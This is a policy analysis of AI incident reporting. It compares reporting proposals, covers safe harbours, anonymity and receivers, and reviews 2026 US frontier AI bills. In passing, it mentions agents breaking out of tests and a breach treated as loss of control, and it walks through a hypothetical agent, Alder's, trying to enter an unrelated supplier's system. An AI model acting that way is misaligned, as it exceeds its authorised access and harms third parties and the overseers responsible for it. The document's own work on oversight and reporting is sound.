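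This would reduce duplicated paperwork, but the file would mainly cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data. It would need different fields to be of much use for frontier incidents. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* suggests fields for evaluations: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. With these fields, a reader could tell whether a model had failed a hacking task once or 20 times. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, an industry body that will write voluntary specifications for assessing AI.

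Wasi and colleagues accept that large companies can take control of a standard and use it to exclude smaller ones, and that a standard can hold back innovation. To address these risks, they propose keeping protocols open and publishing them in numbered versions so that they can change with the technology.

Adopting a standard early risks locking in a poor measure. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its most capable category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Only a handful of models once met that threshold, but the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They wanted regular reviews of the Code and emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years. Hassabis suggests updating tests every quarter, so a test that was no longer informative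 might stay in use for three months instead of two years.

Information standards can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if standards are constantly revised, figures from different years stop being comparable. One way to limit both problems is to keep a few basic fields fixed, such as the date, model version, victim and cause, and revise the rest.

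A field missing from an incident form does less damage than a bad safety test. The person filing can put the information in the description, but a bad test could let a dangerous model through. Perset and colleagues also warn that aligning reporting formats after countries have built their own systems would be costly. It therefore makes sense to agree on a basic incident form early, even while the rules for conduct are still changing.

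### When a standard needs legal force

Voluntary standards tend to last when a company gains nothing by abandoning them. An American bank that wants to share data would make sharing harder by inventing its own format. But a developer that skips a month of testing can release its model a month earlier. Standards for conduct are therefore much more likely than standards for data formats to need legal force, particularly where outsiders can't see whether a company complies.

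App makers wanted banks to use a common format because it made their own work easier. But a common incident form mainly benefits the people who read the reports, and an AI developer may prefer its failures to be hard to compare with a rival's. If reporting stayed voluntary, developers might never agree on a demanding form.

Governments can also promote a common reporting format without a general mandate. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which became a standard requirement largely because the US government demanded it from suppliers. A government could likewise refuse to buy from AI developers that don't use a common incident form, though this wouldn't affect developers that don't want to sell to it.

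Reporting laws may create some of the demand for common standards. From 2027, a developer might have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which gives it good reason to want one form instead of four. The four authorities could accept the same basic fields without agreeing on which incidents a developer must report.

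## Combining a legal minimum with protected voluntary reporting

Even if California, New York, Illinois and the EU all accepted the same form, lawmakers would still have to decide which incidents developers must report on it, and what to do about the rest. Several proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, as aviation does. A full version has three routes:

1. Developers must report defined serious events to an authority by a deadline, or pay a penalty.
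2. Developers and their staff can report near misses through a confidential channel that gives them some legal protection.
3. Users, victims, contractors and researchers can report what they have seen, whether or not the developer knows about it.

Dixon and Frase argued for this combination in 2024 because mandatory reporting misses events outside its scope and voluntary schemes attract too few reports. They also thought that a voluntary option might reduce companies' resistance to the mandatory part.

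Reports from the public have gaps too. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. The public submits these reports, but they are media stories, so they mostly repeat what journalists have already found. A reporting route for people with first-hand knowledge could add much more. An employee of Irregular, for example, could have used one to report the testing fault that affected several developers in 2026.

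### How the 2024 and 2026 proposals differ

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations for improving the reporting laws that already exist. The table sets them beside Dixon and Frase's design.

| Subject | Dixon and Frase | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Duty's scope left for later work | Compulsory reports |
| Training, evaluation and internal use | Not singled out | Included in the duty |
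| Investigation | A new independent agency for significant incidents | Independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses |
| Tracing an agent to its source | Not singled out | More reliable attribution |
| Evidence | Explore automatic recording, as in aircraft | Specify what data developers must preserve |
| Legal protection | Not among the main recommendations | Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports |
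| After the report | Investigators recommend safety measures | Developers plan fixes, someone checks them, and the industry gets the lessons |
| Reports from the public | A separate route | Not among the seven |

Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event in which someone suffered harm. A near miss isn't an incident by that definition, though their design wouldn't stop a developer from reporting one voluntarily. They leave the questions of which types of harm and which companies the reporting duty should cover to later research.

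The two proposals were designed for different groups of companies. Dixon and Frase wanted a framework for AI in every sector, including hiring software and medical chatbots, so a duty to report every near miss would have applied to thousands of businesses. GovAI was writing about a few frontier developers, just after their agents had broken out of tests. Reporting every near miss may be manageable for a dozen companies, even though it would be unworkable for the whole economy.

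The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, even for frontier developers. One argument for this is that an authority can't punish a company for hiding something the authority never hears about. GovAI's recommendation on preserved data would partly solve this problem, because inspectors could check a sample of the records. Suppose an inspector examines a random 5% of a developer's records and recognises any near miss in them. The inspector has a 64% chance of finding at least one near miss if the developer has hidden 20 (1 − 0.95^20), but only a 5% chance if it has hidden one. Sampling would therefore deter repeated concealment much better than it would deter hiding a single event.

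Lawmakers could also compel reports of a few kinds of near miss that are easy to recognise, such as a model leaving its test environment, and leave the rest voluntary. They could protect reports even when they require them. The Forum's worry about candour is mainly about what happens to a company after it reports, which a safe harbour can change.

### Who receives the reports

Wei and Heim list seven dimensions of reporting system design, including who receives reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report. The choice of receiver affects the others. A regulator that receives all the reports can order a repair, but companies will tell it as little as they can. They will probably tell more to an agency with no power to punish them, but that agency can't demand the logs if a report leaves something out.

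The usual compromise is to send compulsory reports to the regulator and voluntary ones to a separate body that passes on only general patterns. That body has to make an exception for imminent danger to life, and developers should know about the exception before they file anything. The arrangement costs more than using a single receiver, and the regulator may miss a connection between a serious incident and the near misses that preceded it.

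ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) suggested that NIST might be a trusted party to run a confidential system. That was more plausible when NIST only wrote standards and tested models by agreement. A bill now before Congress would let CAISI, which is part of NIST, limit how fast a company's models improve. A developer might hesitate to report incidents to an agency that could slow its research.

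The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, made a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department responsible for both regulating AI developers and receiving their incident reports. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would register with the Under Secretary and submit their annual audits, and the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. However, the bill apparently did not let the Under Secretary demand documents about an incident. That could combine the disadvantages of mandatory and voluntary reporting, since companies would be as guarded as they are with a regulator and the Under Secretary would still depend on what they volunteered.

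Investigating incidents is a separate job from reporting them, and it probably needs a permanent legal basis. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major computer breaches, loosely modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. The board criticized Microsoft in a 2024 report, but it had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a breach of American telephone networks. The department could end the board's work with a memo because Congress had never established the board in law.

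Some groups want a dedicated national centre. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, inspired by public cybersecurity schemes, in which the federal government would collect, analyse and distribute the data. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported a similar call from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The Forum hopes to extend its own sharing to other frontier developers and is exploring what to share with governments. Its channel already works and its members know one another, but it does not include victims such as Services Australia. A public centre could include victims and contractors. The experience of the US cybersecurity service suggests that such a centre would also have to work hard to keep its members. The Forum warns that a vague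 mandate gives some recipients too much low-value information and others too little information.

### What a safe harbour should protect

Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The law could protect only the report or the whole event, and the narrower protection is much easier to defend. Under it, a victim couldn't use the report in court but could still sue using their own records or the developer's logs. If the law protected the whole event, a company could cause serious harm, report it promptly and owe nothing.

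It should also have conditions. A sensible safe harbour would not apply if the developer:

- caused the event deliberately or hid it first
- filed a report that it knew was false or incomplete
- destroyed records
- failed to warn an outsider whose system was at risk

Kolt and colleagues would add legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Otherwise a company could gain protection by filing a vague report about everything.

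Even a perfect safe harbour removes only the legal risk of reporting. In the earlier example of six developers, reporting left a developer 6 units worse off before any legal risk. Suppose a report also creates a 20% chance of a claim for 50 units, adding an expected loss of 10. A safe harbour can reduce the total loss from 16 to 6, but the developer still does better by staying silent. It needs something in return for reporting, such as access to other companies' lessons, or a smaller fine for a later serious incident if it had already reported the warning signs.

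Protecting the company doesn't protect its employees, who may know about near misses that their managers would rather not report. In its memo, ARI asks for guarantees against retaliation for employees who report credible dangers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* later criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Anonymity among a handful of companies

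Removing a company's name does little to hide it among the Forum's six members. If a report mentions a kind of product that only two of them sell, a reader has a one-in-two chance of guessing who filed it. If one of those two ran three-quarters of the tests in which the reported kind of event could happen, a reader who guesses that company will be right about 75% of the time.

The receiver could wait until three companies have reported similar events and then publish a combined account, much as statistical agencies withhold figures that cover too few businesses. But the third report might take a year to arrive, which is too long to leave developers unaware of a dangerous fault. In urgent cases, the receiver could tell developers what to check without describing the event that prompted the warning. They would then learn less about the cause and might not realise that their own systems have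 the same problem in a different form.

Rivals will often guess which developer filed an anonymous report, so legal limits on how anyone may use a report protect developers more dependably than anonymity does. Anonymity is more useful for individual employees, because a frontier developer has thousands of them.

### One near miss, from detection to lesson

Suppose a developer called Alder is testing an agent before release. The agent tries to enter the computer system of a medical supplier unrelated to the test. An automatic control blocks it and alerts the staff.

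1. On the first day, Alder's engineers stop the test and save the logs, the model version and a list of the agent's permissions. They search earlier tests and find two similar attempts, both blocked.
2. On day 2, Alder's lawyers conclude that the legal duty doesn't apply, because the agent never got in and nobody came to harm. Alder warns the supplier anyway.
3. On day 4, Alder files a confidential report. It says that it doesn't yet know the cause.
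4. On day 9, two analysts at the reporting centre phone Alder's engineers. They learn that a contractor set up the test, and they match the case with a report from one of the contractor's employees and a near miss at a second developer.
5. On day 14, the centre tells every developer and testing company which setting to check, without naming anyone, and asks for a reply within ten days. Two more developers find the same fault.
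6. On day 60, Alder sends the centre the results of a repeat test, which show that its repair works.
7. At the end of the quarter, the centre publishes a short account of one fault that affected four developers.

If the agent had entered the supplier's system and caused serious harm, Alder would have had to report the incident to the regulator by the legal deadline, even if it had also used the confidential channel. Under GovAI's version, the law would require Alder to report even the blocked attempt.

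The process could fail at several points. An engineer might dismiss the alert as a false alarm, a lawyer might decide that a voluntary report isn't worth the risk, or the other developers might ignore the warning, since the centre can't force them to reply. GovAI's final recommendation, that someone should follow up on repairs and make sure lessons reach the whole industry, would help with the last of these problems. GovAI says the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely, even after an incident they have reported.

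### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table is based mainly on its comparison of the proposals.

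| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Main approach | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before a model's release | Government safety standards that models must meet |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
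| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Status | Not passed | Not passed | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would require developers to report incidents, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability makes the design of a safe harbour more important, because if reports could be used in court, developers would have to provide evidence against themselves. A rule that protects reports from use in court but leaves victims' claims intact would suit the bill well.

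The July version of FRONTIER had a much broader reporting duty than California's SB 53. It would have required a report within 72 hours, and three of its four types of critical safety incident did not require any harm. One of these was loss of control over a model, which on a natural reading would have covered the Hugging Face breach. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, explains that the July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

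Allowing stronger state laws means more duplicate reports, but if a federal threshold turns out to be too high, as California's did, a state can set a lower one without waiting for Congress.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a narrower bill that deals only with reporting, the AI Incident Reporting Act from Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. The bill leaves the hardest question, where to set the thresholds, to the department, which would consult developers and other experts.

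None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July version went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and lists no action since. The bill's original lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, is not formally backing the revision, so SAFE is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican sponsor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but President Trump could still veto a bill. Most of SAFE's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect, so if it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face breach.

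### Objections to the compulsory part

Companies may write compulsory reports mainly to protect themselves. A hybrid system limits this problem by requiring reports only of serious events, where a company would probably be defensive anyway. Preserved logs and independent investigators also help, because a company gains little from a vague report if investigators can read the records. Dixon and Frase cite evidence that places with mandatory reporting had higher reporting rates, a more positive safety culture and fewer adverse events. These are only associations, and places where people already cared about safety may have been more willing to make reporting compulsory.

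A low threshold could also overwhelm the authority, depending on what counts as one report. If frontier developers filed 3,000 near-miss reports a year and each took two hours to read and sort, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about four full-time analysts. But OpenAI's search for affected organisations covered billions of agent runs. If one run in 10,000 counted as a near miss, a billion runs would produce 100,000 reports and occupy 125 analysts. Developers should therefore file one report for each cause and state how often it occurred. With that rule, the Forum's concern about too many reports looks like a reason to write the duty carefully rather than to exclude near misses.

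The objection about security is harder to answer. A central store of weaknesses in the most capable AI models would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. If each of six developers has a 2% chance a year of losing its own file of weaknesses, together they would lose an average of 0.12 files a year. Adding a central copy of all six files, with the same 2% risk, would double the expected loss to 0.24, and a single theft from it would expose all six companies at once.

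The centre can reduce the danger by holding less information. It needs to know the type of fault and the remedy, but the developer can keep the working details, and the centre can delete what it no longer needs. A useful warning often doesn't require those details. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies withheld their methods, but network operators still learned what they had to replace. Withholding details works less well when a weakness has no remedy yet.

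Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size. If reporting takes $500,000 of staff time a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 5% for one earning $10 million. This objection is fairly weak for frontier developers, because a company that can pay to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations can also pay for incident reporting. It is stronger against annual audits and embedded inspectors. The July FRONTIER bill dealt with this by requiring incident reports from every frontier developer but annual audits only from large ones. Its power to raise the thresholds would also spare small companies as computing gets cheaper, but would not address a dangerous model that needed less computing to train.

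Finally, a national reporting duty may not cover foreign developers or models that anyone can download. A country can impose duties on foreign companies that sell there, as the EU does. Incidents involving downloaded models are unlikely to be reported except through the third route, which is for victims, hosting companies and researchers.

Reports from the leading American developers would still help. The open-weight models that AISI tested trailed closed ones by several months in hacking ability, so a report of an incident at a closed developer, if shared, can give everyone else early notice of what downloadable models may soon be able to do.
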